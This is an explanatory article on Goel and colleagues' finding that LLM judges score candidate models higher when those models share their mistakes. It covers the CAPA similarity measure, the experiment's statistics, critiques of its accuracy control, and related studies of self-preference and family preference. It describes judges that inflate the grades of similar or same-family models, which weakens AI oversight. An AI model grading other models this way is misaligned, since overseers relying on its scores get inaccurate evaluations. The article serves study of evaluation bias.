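# Shashwat Goel and colleagues' finding that LLM judges favor models similar to themselves

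## What did the paper ask, and how does it measure similarity between models?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to give higher grades to other models whose mistakes resemble their own. The pattern held after they controlled for the graded models' accuracy.

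Goel and colleagues studied LLM-as-a-judge, the practice of using one model (the judge) to score or compare the answers of other models (the candidates). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the approach and made the case for it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A simple program cannot check an open-ended answer against a key, and human ratings are slow and expensive. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. A judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer by comparing it with a known correct one. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first and answers padded with repetition. When Soumik (2026) tested five newer models in *Judging the Judges*, the position effect had almost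 disappeared, and some models favored longer answers while others favored shorter ones.

Another worry is self-preference, where a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. The usual precaution is not to let a model judge itself. Some leaderboards leave the judge model out of their rankings, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that many researchers use a separate model for grading. This works only if the separate model is neutral, and Goel's group asked whether it is. Two models from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and if they picked up the same misconceptions, one could mark the other's wrong answers as correct much as it would its own. The paper calls it affinity bias when a judge scores candidates higher because they resemble it. The term comes from research on human recruiters, who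 tend to prefer applicants with skills like their own.

The paper has nine authors. Shashwat Goel conceived the project and proposed the similarity measure. Joschka Strüber led the experiments with judges, and Ilze Amanda Auzina led the statistical analysis and worked out the measure's mathematical properties. Goel began a PhD in 2024 at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, advised by co-authors Jonas Geiping and Douwe Kiela. Before that, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he earned computer science degrees at IIIT Hyderabad, with a thesis on machine unlearning (removing particular data or knowledge from a trained model), and spent half a year in an AI alignment research program under Dan Hendrycks.

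Goel and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in February 2025. They presented it at ICLR 2025 and then, in July, as a spotlight poster at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They released lm-sim, a software package that computes their similarity measure and several alternatives. The paper also reports that a strong model gains more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two make different mistakes.

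### Why simple agreement misleads

Counting how often two models agree on the same test can overstate how similar they are, because accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions and both wrong on another 1 percent, for a total of 82 percent. For two independent models with 50 percent accuracy, the total is only 50 percent. The first pair therefore looks much more similar, although neither pair agrees more often than chance would produce at its accuracy.

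Raw agreement can't be used to test whether judges favor similar models. A model that answers correctly earns high scores and also agrees with any accurate judge, so agreement would rise with judgment scores even if every judge were perfectly fair.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, had met the same problem in research on vision. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks stumble over the same pictures as people do, and accuracy could not tell them, since two systems can make equally many mistakes on entirely different pictures. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share that independent systems of the same accuracy would reach. Its form comes from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for checking how far two people who rate the same material agree beyond chance:

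error consistency = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. For two systems with accuracies a₁ and a₂, E equals a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting E removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The denominator, 1 − E, is the most agreement that could remain, so a value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. By this measure, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of three experiments with altered images.

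Error consistency has two defects when applied to language models on multiple-choice tests. First, it records only whether each answer is right, so two models that both miss a question count as agreeing even if one chose B and the other D. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) raises the same objection for image classifiers and describes a remedy, Misclassification Agreement, a kappa computed only on the items that both systems get wrong. Second, error consistency uses only final answers and ignores the probability a language model assigns to each option, so it does not capture the difference between a model that barely prefers B to C and one that is sure of B.

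### How CAPA works

CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, keeps the kappa formula and changes both of its ingredients:

CAPA = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Observed agreement now includes the models' probabilities:

O = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(x, i) · p₂(x, i)

O is the chance that the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, averaged over the N questions. The first model gives option i of question x the probability p₁(x, i), and the second gives it p₂(x, i). If each model draws an answer at random according to its own probabilities, the product of these probabilities is the chance that both pick option i. Adding the products over all the options gives the chance of a matching answer on question x.

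Chance agreement becomes:

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · (1/N) Σₓ 1/(kₓ − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that each model puts on the correct option, which are close to plain accuracy when a model's confidence matches its success rate. The number of options in question x is kₓ. The first term is the chance that both models are right. The rest is the chance that both are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they then choose the same wrong option. With four options, three are wrong, so two models choosing among those at random would agree one time in three. If every question has only two options, there is only one wrong option, so the extra factor equals 1, and CAPA computed without probabilities reduces to error consistency.

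The difference shows in an example where two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always putting all their probability on a single option. Each model gets 70 right. Both are right on 55, both are wrong on 15, and exactly one is right on the other 30. For error consistency, O = 0.70 and E = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the score is 0.12/0.42 = 0.286.

For CAPA, E is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and O depends on how often the models picked the same wrong option on the 15 questions they both missed. If they did so all 15 times, O is 0.70 and CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.375. If they did so 5 times, O is 0.60 and CAPA is (0.60 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.167. Error consistency is 0.286 in both cases.

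Goel and colleagues show what the probabilities add with a test of two questions, each with options A and B. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models answer A twice. The correct answers are A and then B, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is 1, the maximum.

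CAPA is much lower. The chance of a matching answer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, so O is 0.61. Each model puts an average of 0.55 on the correct option, so E = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is then 0.105/0.495, or 0.21. Both models give the highest probability to the same option on each question, but their sampled answers would often differ.

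The drawback is that CAPA mixes resemblance with confidence. The second model's similarity to an exact copy of itself is only 0.09, lower than its similarity to the more confident model, because two copies of an unsure model often draw different answers. The paper includes a proof that CAPA is always below 1. It can come close to 1 only when both models are nearly certain of their answers.

Goel's group chose not to use Cohen's kappa as it stands. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, but the letters on a multiple-choice test are not fixed categories, since anyone can reshuffle the options. In the two-question example, both models always choose A, so their expected chance agreement is 100 percent and ordinary kappa is 0. Goel's group also rejected Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that treats both raters as draws from a single population. For two models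 with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8, this would mean using a common accuracy of 0.5, which gives an expected agreement of 50 percent on a two-option test. Independent models with those accuracies would agree on only 32 percent of the questions.

### Limits of the measure

The paper's description of CAPA as a measure of overlap in mistakes is only partly accurate, because shared correct answers also raise CAPA when there are more of them than chance predicts. In the 100-question example, independent models would both be right on 49 questions, but the two models are both right on 55. Even if they never chose the same wrong option, O would be 0.55 and CAPA would be slightly positive, at 0.063.

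This is tolerable because, if two models' accuracies are both fixed at 70 percent, every additional question they both get right means one more they both get wrong. CAPA therefore combines two kinds of similarity, failing on the same questions and giving the same wrong answers to them.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement whether the models are right or wrong, while someone who combines several models as a safeguard cares about what happens when they fail. Their alternative takes the cases in which at least one model is wrong, finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer, and then corrects for chance. Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, which takes the questions that both models miss and finds the share on which they choose the same option. The table below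 shows the measures for the 100-question example, with the last column not yet corrected for chance.

| Same wrong option, out of 15 joint errors | Error consistency | CAPA | Same answer when both are wrong | Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.286 | 0.375 | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.167 | 33% | 11% |
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.063 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the models give the same wrong answer on exactly one third of the questions they both get wrong, which is the rate expected if each picked at random among the three wrong options. The positive CAPA in that row comes entirely from the models tending to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong.

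CAPA's chance baseline is a more serious problem. It assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but test writers try to include tempting wrong options, which draw more of the errors. Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, pairs of models gave the same answer on about 60 percent of the questions both had missed, compared with the one third expected from an even spread. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with an expected 13 percent. Nearly every pair of models was above the baseline. Some of the excess may come from shared training data or a common ancestor, and some from wrong options that would attract almost any reader, but both raise CAPA.

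Tieman and Markou handle this by estimating the baseline separately for each question, using the answers of the other models in their pool of 38. This removes the effect of a popular wrong option, but it would also hide a blind spot common to the whole pool. Popular wrong options probably matter less when comparing candidates under one judge than when reading a single CAPA value as a measure of how closely related two models are, because a tempting option tends to raise every candidate's similarity to the judge.

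Question difficulty can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues point out that neither their own measure nor CAPA accounts for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to the truth. If two unrelated models always get the easy half of a test right and have a 40 percent chance on each question in the hard half, each averages 70 percent accuracy. They will both be right on an average of 58 percent of the questions, well above the 49 percent that the formula gives for independent models.

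Finally, CAPA needs a fixed list of options, while people mostly use chatbots for free text, where two correct answers may share hardly a word. For tasks in which a program checks a short answer against a key, Goel's group offers a version that doesn't use probabilities. It sets chance agreement to a₁a₂, on the reasoning that two independent models will almost never write the same wrong answer. CAPA has no version for essays or advice. The judge experiment avoided this problem by using questions that exist in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. It measured similarity on the multiple-choice answers and gave the free-form answers to the judges.

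## Do judges score similar models higher once accuracy is held constant?

Goel and colleagues took the questions for the judge experiment from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 subjects. Some multiple-choice questions can't be answered without their options, such as "Which of these is a prime number?" To remove these, the researchers used one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, to check whether each question could be answered from its text alone. The model gave a yes-or-no verdict and, in a second pass, a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a question if the verdict was yes or the score was above a threshold, which left 8,707 of the original 12,032.

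The 39 candidates were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Fourteen belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, nine to Meta's Llama, six to Google's Gemma-2, five to Falcon3 and four to SmolLM2, and the last was Microsoft's Phi-4. Many appeared in two versions, a base model trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests.

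The nine judges were three Qwen2.5 models, three Llama models, two Gemma-2 models and Mistral's Ministral-8B, all instruction-tuned. The researchers left each judge out of its own list of candidates, so the results can't come from self-preference. Eight judges had 38 candidates each, and Ministral-8B, which was not a candidate, had 39.

Each candidate answered the questions twice. For the multiple-choice version, the researchers used existing records from a Hugging Face leaderboard, which show the probability each model gave to each option. From these they calculated each candidate's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The models had to choose an option without first writing out any reasoning.

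In the free-form version, the candidates saw no answer options and reasoned step by step before answering. A program then extracted each final answer. The judge saw only the question and that answer, with no reference answer, and replied 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, without explanation. The candidate's judgment score is the share of 1s.

### Results

Judgment scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because more accurate candidates tend to be more similar to a capable judge, even with CAPA's correction for chance.

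Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which hold accuracy constant. This amounts to predicting each candidate's judgment score from its accuracy, predicting its similarity to the judge in the same way, and then checking whether candidates with unexpectedly high similarity also have unexpectedly high scores. With s for similarity, j for judgment score and a for accuracy, the formula is:

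partial correlation = (r_sj − r_sa · r_ja) / √((1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_ja²))

Each r is the ordinary correlation between two of the quantities. All nine partial correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for 12 to 42 percent of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

The researchers also ran a regression for each judge to estimate how much the judgment score changes with similarity when accuracy is fixed, and with accuracy when similarity is fixed. The table orders the judges by how much their scores change with accuracy.

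| Judge | Partial correlation (95% confidence interval) | Similarity coefficient | Accuracy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 (0.34 to 0.77) | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 (0.34 to 0.77) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.81) | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 (0.41 to 0.80) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 (0.41 to 0.80) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 (0.13 to 0.66) | 0.41 | 0.86 |
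| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 (0.14 to 0.67) | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 (0.03 to 0.60) | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.66) | 0.47 | 1.04 |

For Qwen2.5-72B, the full equation is:

judgment score = 0.064 + 0.474 × CAPA + 1.043 × accuracy

A candidate with 50 percent accuracy and a CAPA of 0.2 has a predicted score of 68 percent. A candidate with the same accuracy and a CAPA of 0.3 has a predicted score of 73 percent, which is 4.7 points higher. The confidence interval for this difference is wide, from about 1.3 to 8.2 points.

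The stronger judges' scores rise more with accuracy. Ten extra points of accuracy go with about 4 extra points from Ministral-8B and about 10 from Qwen2.5-72B. The similarity coefficients are harder to compare because an unsure judge has a fairly low CAPA with every candidate, and this narrow range makes the change in score per unit of CAPA look larger. That may explain some of Llama-3.1-8B's coefficient of 1.15. Partial correlations don't depend on the units, and they are also lower for the four judges with at least 32 billion parameters (0.35 to 0.45) than for the five smaller ones (0.60 to 0.65).

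Goel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two models graded by Qwen2.5-72B. The judge marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41 percent correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51 percent correctly, so the judge scored the less accurate model higher.

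Similarity may not explain the whole reversal. At equal CAPA, the equation predicts that Qwen2.5-7B would score about 10 points lower than Llama-3.1-70B, but it scored 4 points higher. For similarity alone to explain that 14-point difference, Qwen's CAPA with the judge would have to be about 0.30 higher than Llama's. Individual scores typically differ from the equation's predictions by about 6 points, so some of the gap could be noise.

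The paper contains two reporting errors, neither of which affects its main finding. The average raw correlation between CAPA and judgment scores is 0.84 in the main text but 0.9 in the appendix. Goel and colleagues use the higher figure to argue that CAPA tracks judgment scores better than error consistency does, which has a correlation of 0.85. If 0.84 is right, CAPA has no advantage on this test. The appendix also gives 0.35 as the lowest similarity coefficient, for Llama-3.3-70B, but that number is the judge's partial correlation. Its coefficient in the regression tables is 0.49, and the lowest coefficient in those tables is 0.41, for Qwen2.5-32B.

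### Does the control for accuracy work?

On their conference poster, Goel and colleagues wrote that scores rise with similarity "even when controlling for true accuracy". They measured this accuracy from multiple-choice answers that the candidate models gave without reasoning, but the judges graded free-form answers that the candidates wrote after reasoning. Goel and colleagues describe both procedures in the paper but don't discuss what the mismatch means for the control.

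Suppose two candidates each get 50 percent on the multiple-choice version. Reasoning helps the first more than the second, so the first gets 70 percent of the free-form questions right and the second gets 55 percent. A fair judge would score them 70 and 55. If the first candidate is also more similar to the judge, the analysis would count the 15-point difference as an effect of similarity, even though it reflects a real difference in accuracy.

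A check in the paper's appendix suggests that something like this happened. Goel and colleagues had five of the larger judges grade the free-form answers again, this time showing them the correct option and all the wrong ones, and took the majority verdict. Most candidates did about 5 to 10 percent worse than on multiple choice, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did particularly well in free form. Five of the nine judges in the main experiment come from those two families. So when a Qwen judge gives an instruction-tuned Qwen candidate a higher score than its multiple-choice accuracy would predict, part of the extra score may be deserved. The paper's own example involves one of these candidates, Qwen2.5-7B.

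The exception could be a bias, because three of the five graders were Qwen or Gemma models. But the other two were Llama models, and Llama candidates showed no such advantage. Reference answers also leave a grader much less room for error, which is the main result of Chandak, Goel and colleagues' *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a later paper that Goel co-led. They had DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, grade answers to difficult mathematics problems and compared its verdicts with those of a program that checks such answers. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. The strong free-form results of the Qwen and Gemma models are therefore probably real.

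The same study gives another reason to doubt multiple-choice accuracy as a control. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct MMLU-Pro option without seeing the question. It was right 41 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing, so the options alone reveal many of the answers. Models may not use these clues when they can read the question, but the rankings of several models changed when the researchers graded free-form answers instead.

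Similarity and accuracy rise together, so an imperfect control for accuracy can distort the result. If multiple-choice accuracy measures only part of a candidate's real ability, similarity can act as a proxy for the rest, and even a fair judge will seem to favor similar models. The formula for partial correlation shows how large this effect could be, though the paper doesn't make this calculation.

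Take a fair judge, whose scores equal the candidates' true free-form accuracy. Let those scores have a correlation of 0.84 with similarity, as in the paper, and 0.95 with multiple-choice accuracy. If similarity and multiple-choice accuracy are related only through true accuracy, their correlation is 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.798. The partial correlation is then:

(0.84 − 0.798 × 0.95) / √((1 − 0.798²)(1 − 0.95²)) = 0.44

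This is close to what the experiment found for Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the calculation assumes no bias. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.95 between the two kinds of accuracy. At 0.99, the partial correlation would be only 0.21. Reaching the 0.65 found for some of the smaller judges would require a correlation as low as 0.83, which is hard to believe when most candidates ranked in nearly the same order on both versions of the test. An imperfect control for accuracy could therefore explain much of the effect among the large judges, but probably not all of it among the small ones.

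Instruction tuning may add to the problem, even for judges outside the Qwen and Gemma families. Goel and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models were overconfident in their multiple-choice answers, while the base models' confidence roughly matched how often they were right. Because CAPA tends to be higher for confident models, an instruction-tuned candidate may look more similar to any judge than its base version does. If it also gains more from answering in free form, as the Qwen and Gemma models did, its similarity and the score it deserves will rise together under all nine judges. Error consistency, which ignores confidence, also correlates with the scores, but the reported correlation of 0.85 doesn't control for accuracy.

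### Evidence that the judges were too generous

The judges were not fair in the sense used in the calculation above. Goel and colleagues compared the judges' scores with the verdicts of the five-model panel. Most judges ranked the candidates roughly correctly but consistently marked too many wrong answers as correct.

Llama-3.1-8B was lenient with all candidates, even the weakest, while Qwen2.5-72B was good at catching weak candidates' mistakes but became more lenient as candidates got stronger. For a candidate with no correct answers and a CAPA of zero, the regressions predict a score of 33 percent from Llama-3.1-8B and 6 percent from Qwen2.5-72B.

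Goel and colleagues interpret this as affinity bias, because the stronger candidates were also more similar to Qwen2.5-72B. Another possibility is that strong models make more plausible mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. Comparing candidates that are equally accurate in their free-form answers but differ in their similarity to the judge would help separate the two explanations. The panel's verdicts would allow this comparison, since they cover the same answers the judges graded, but the paper's partial correlations and regressions use multiple-choice accuracy.

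The mismatch between the two formats could also hide some bias. A candidate that picks a wrong option when it has to answer at once may reach a different answer after reasoning. CAPA would then only roughly measure how similar the candidate and the judge are on the answers being graded, and rough measurement usually makes a real relationship look weaker.

Studies that avoid the mismatch still find some favoritism. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the same multiple-choice responses that simulated judges graded, and found that the judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own developer. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controls for the quality of each answer, found that GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own family, but found no such preference in Llama or Mistral judges.

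### How much data is there?

Each regression has only 38 or 39 data points, one for each candidate, although the experiment produced millions of individual verdicts. The confidence intervals assume that these points are independent, but fourteen of the candidates are Qwen2.5 models, and many are the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, and another 7.6 points more likely if they shared a base architecture.

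If one Qwen model does better than expected under a Qwen judge, other Qwen models probably will too, so they add less evidence than unrelated models would. If the 38 candidates provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the confidence intervals for all four judges with at least 32 billion parameters would include zero, though only barely for Llama-3.1-70B. The intervals for the five smaller judges would stay above zero. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but it shows that the results for the large judges are fragile. The published interval for Llama-3.3-70B already extends down to 0.03.

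All nine judges showed the effect in the same direction, which supports the paper's finding. But their results are not independent, because the judges graded almost the same candidates on the same questions. If multiple-choice accuracy understates the ability of certain candidates, that error affects every judge's result.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between similarity and scores. They write that researchers could establish that similarity itself raises scores if they could make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem. They also list the restriction to multiple-choice questions as a limitation. They suggest that when a judge reads a full solution instead of a short final answer, style preferences it shares with the model could also affect the score.

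## Is it favoritism, or does the judge share the mistake?

Goel and colleagues present their result as a generalization of self-preference and call it favoritism. But a judge may also give a similar model extra credit because the judge would have made the same mistake, in which case it would give that wrong answer the same credit whoever wrote it.

### Earlier research on self-preference and recruiters

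Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied an older kind of automatic grader. It doesn't reply with a verdict. Its score for a summary is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the summary's words:

score = Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, S)

Here hₜ is the summary's t-th token (a word or part of a word), and S is either the original article or a human-written reference summary. Text to which the model assigns a higher probability gets a higher score by definition. Liu and colleagues had 20 such graders score summaries of news articles, and the graders tended to overrate summaries from the model they were built on. The bias was stronger when the graders had no reference summary. Shared training could also matter more than model family. Some graders built on the T5 model had extra training on a particular set of summaries, and they preferred BART models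 with the same training to T5 models without it.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked whether chat models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 percent of the time. With extra training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90 percent, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers also swapped the labels that showed who had written each summary. On one of two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the other writer's summary, which now carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or with Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference, and that a model can prefer its own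 text without recognizing it.

For the comparison with human recruiters, Goel's group cites *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?* (2012), in which Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga studied the entry exams for Spanish judges and prosecutors from 2003 to 2007. A lottery assigned each candidate to a committee, and candidates who were strong in their committee members' fields were more likely to succeed.

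In the working-paper version, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2009) explain this result without assuming that examiners prefer similar people. Committees graded more strictly in the subjects they knew best, because they could judge quality there more accurately. Candidates had to pass two oral exams on different subjects, and the stricter exam mostly let through people who were strong in the committee's own field. The successful candidates therefore resembled their examiners even if the examiners had no preference for similar people. Language models are instead too lenient with mistakes they share, but this can also raise a similar model's score without any such preference.

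### How a shared mistake raises the score

A judge could score similar models higher for at least three reasons. It may accept a wrong answer because it would give the same answer itself. It may also give higher scores to text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) attributes judges' preference for their own model family to this familiarity. Finally, the judge may recognize the writer as itself or a close relative and raise the score for that reason, which is the only one of the three that is favoritism in the ordinary sense.

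Shared error alone can produce a large effect. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 questions and accepts only answers that match its own. Two candidates are each right on 60 questions, 55 of which the judge also gets right. The candidates differ only in how often they repeat the judge's wrong answers.

| | Judge's verdict | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Accepts | 55 | 55 |
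| Only the candidate right | Rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge right | Rejects | 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Accepts | 20 | 5 |
| Both wrong, different answers | Rejects | 5 | 20 |
| Judgment score | | 75 | 60 |

Candidate A scores 15 points higher than Candidate B, although the two are equally accurate and the judge applies the same rule to both. Candidate B's score is correct only by coincidence, because the judge rejects five of its right answers and accepts five of its wrong ones.

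This judge's scores also have a simple relationship to CAPA. It accepts an answer exactly when the two models agree, so the judgment score equals the observed agreement, O. Rearranging the CAPA formula gives:

judgment score = E + (1 − E) × CAPA

If each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one option, E is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.46. Candidate A's CAPA is 0.54 and candidate B's is 0.26. At this accuracy, the score rises by 0.54 for each unit of CAPA, within the 0.41 to 0.61 range that Goel's group estimated for its four largest judges. The match is partly luck, since real judges can accept answers they wouldn't have given, and the experiment measured similarity on a different version of the questions. Still, shared error alone could produce an effect about as large as the one the group found.

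Kim and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with real models. They took the most accurate model from each developer and used its multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. These judges overrated models from their own developer. Familiarity and recognition can't explain this, because the judges never read the candidates' text. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge used as an answer key marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

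Models can share errors without being related. On the HELM leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. When two models were both wrong, they were about 2 percentage points more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, and about 5 points more likely for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model.

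Goel's judges read the candidates' answers, but a short final answer has little style to recognize. Familiarity is also hard to separate from shared error in such a short text, because the answer a judge finds most predictable is usually the one it would give. Shared error is therefore the most likely explanation for whatever part of the judges' preference for similar models is real bias.

### Do judges prefer their own wrong answers to other models' wrong answers?

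If judges favor themselves, they should treat their own mistakes better than other models' mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies of self-preference. They selected comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge would vote for itself anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured the judge's vote again:

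excess self-preference = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5 percent of the vote, but the excess after the comparison was only 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0 percent of the vote, with an excess of 19.3 points after the comparison.

Averaged over the judges, measured self-preference fell by 99 percent on mathematics problems, 83 percent on translation, 79 percent on general instructions and 68 percent on questions about common misconceptions. Some judges still had a large excess, but a judge with a negative excess counts as a drop of more than 100 percent, which raises the average drop. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20.0 points, though this was based on only 20 questions. On MMLU, 7 of 11 judges still had a statistically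 significant excess.

The result was most striking on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave it 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' worse summaries.

If a judge votes for a bad answer because it wrote that answer, its support should fall when the answer is replaced with another model's bad answer. In most cases, support fell little or not at all, which weakens the claim that judges favor their own answers. Much of what earlier studies measured as self-preference was difficulty in grading questions the judge had answered wrong.

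The test subtracts the effect of shared errors, so they could still be affecting the judge's scores. A judge that accepts a particular misconception from any model has no excess self-preference, but it will overrate every candidate with that misconception. This study uses credit for other models' mistakes as its baseline, but that credit is the effect Goel's experiment measures.

A judge that guesses on hard questions would also have no excess, so the result isn't direct evidence for shared error. In a related check, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. If judges favored answers that repeat their exact mistake, these replacements should get more votes than other wrong answers, and the excess should shrink. Averaged over the 11 judges, the excess was close to zero with either kind of replacement. This counts somewhat against shared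 error, but the check is rough. Its figures disagree with the main results for some judges, including Gemma-2-27B, whose excess is positive on all three tasks in one table and negative on average in the other. The judges also saw a better answer next to the wrong one, while Goel's judges saw each answer alone.

### Family preference when no judge grades itself

Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out replacement answers from the judge's own family hardly changed their results, which suggests that family preference is weak. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, designed an experiment to measure this preference directly. They used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers.

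Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others doesn't isolate family preference, because the difference also depends on the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent support and the other families an average of 46.0 percent, but Qwen's answers were the strongest, and the other judges also gave them high support. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7 percent and the others 50.1 percent, so it looks unbiased, but only because Yi's answers were the weakest.

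Awuni and colleagues therefore held the candidate fixed and varied the judge. The three other judges gave Qwen 54.4 percent, which is 7.6 points less than the Qwen judge did. They gave Yi 42.1 percent, also 7.6 points less than the Yi judge did. So the two judges favored their own families equally. The algebra shows why this works. Write the support that judge j gives candidate c as:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

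The term b_c is the general strength of the candidate's family, and γ_jc is the extra support from pairing judge j with candidate c. Both average to zero across families. For a family f, comparing candidates under one judge gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which still includes the family's strength. Comparing judges on one candidate cancels that strength and leaves (4/3)γ_ff.

Measured this way, support from a judge of the same family was 6.7 points higher on average, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. The difference remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human raters' opinions on a subset of the answers, though the raters often disagreed with each other.

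Awuni and colleagues then tested whether familiarity could explain the preference. Earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues had suggested that judges favor text they find easier to predict. In this study, judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. In a regression with controls for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, so the odds of support were about 35 percent higher for same-family answers. Adding text likelihood reduced the coefficient by 61 percent, to 0.116, or about 12 percent higher odds. Similarity of style and content, which they measured by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of the texts), didn't predict support.

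Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect, so the 61 percent doesn't measure how much of the family preference familiarity causes. Likelihood may also be a proxy for shared error, because an answer that repeats the judge's misconception will be easier for it to predict. The prompts had no answer key, so Awuni and colleagues couldn't separate familiarity from shared error.

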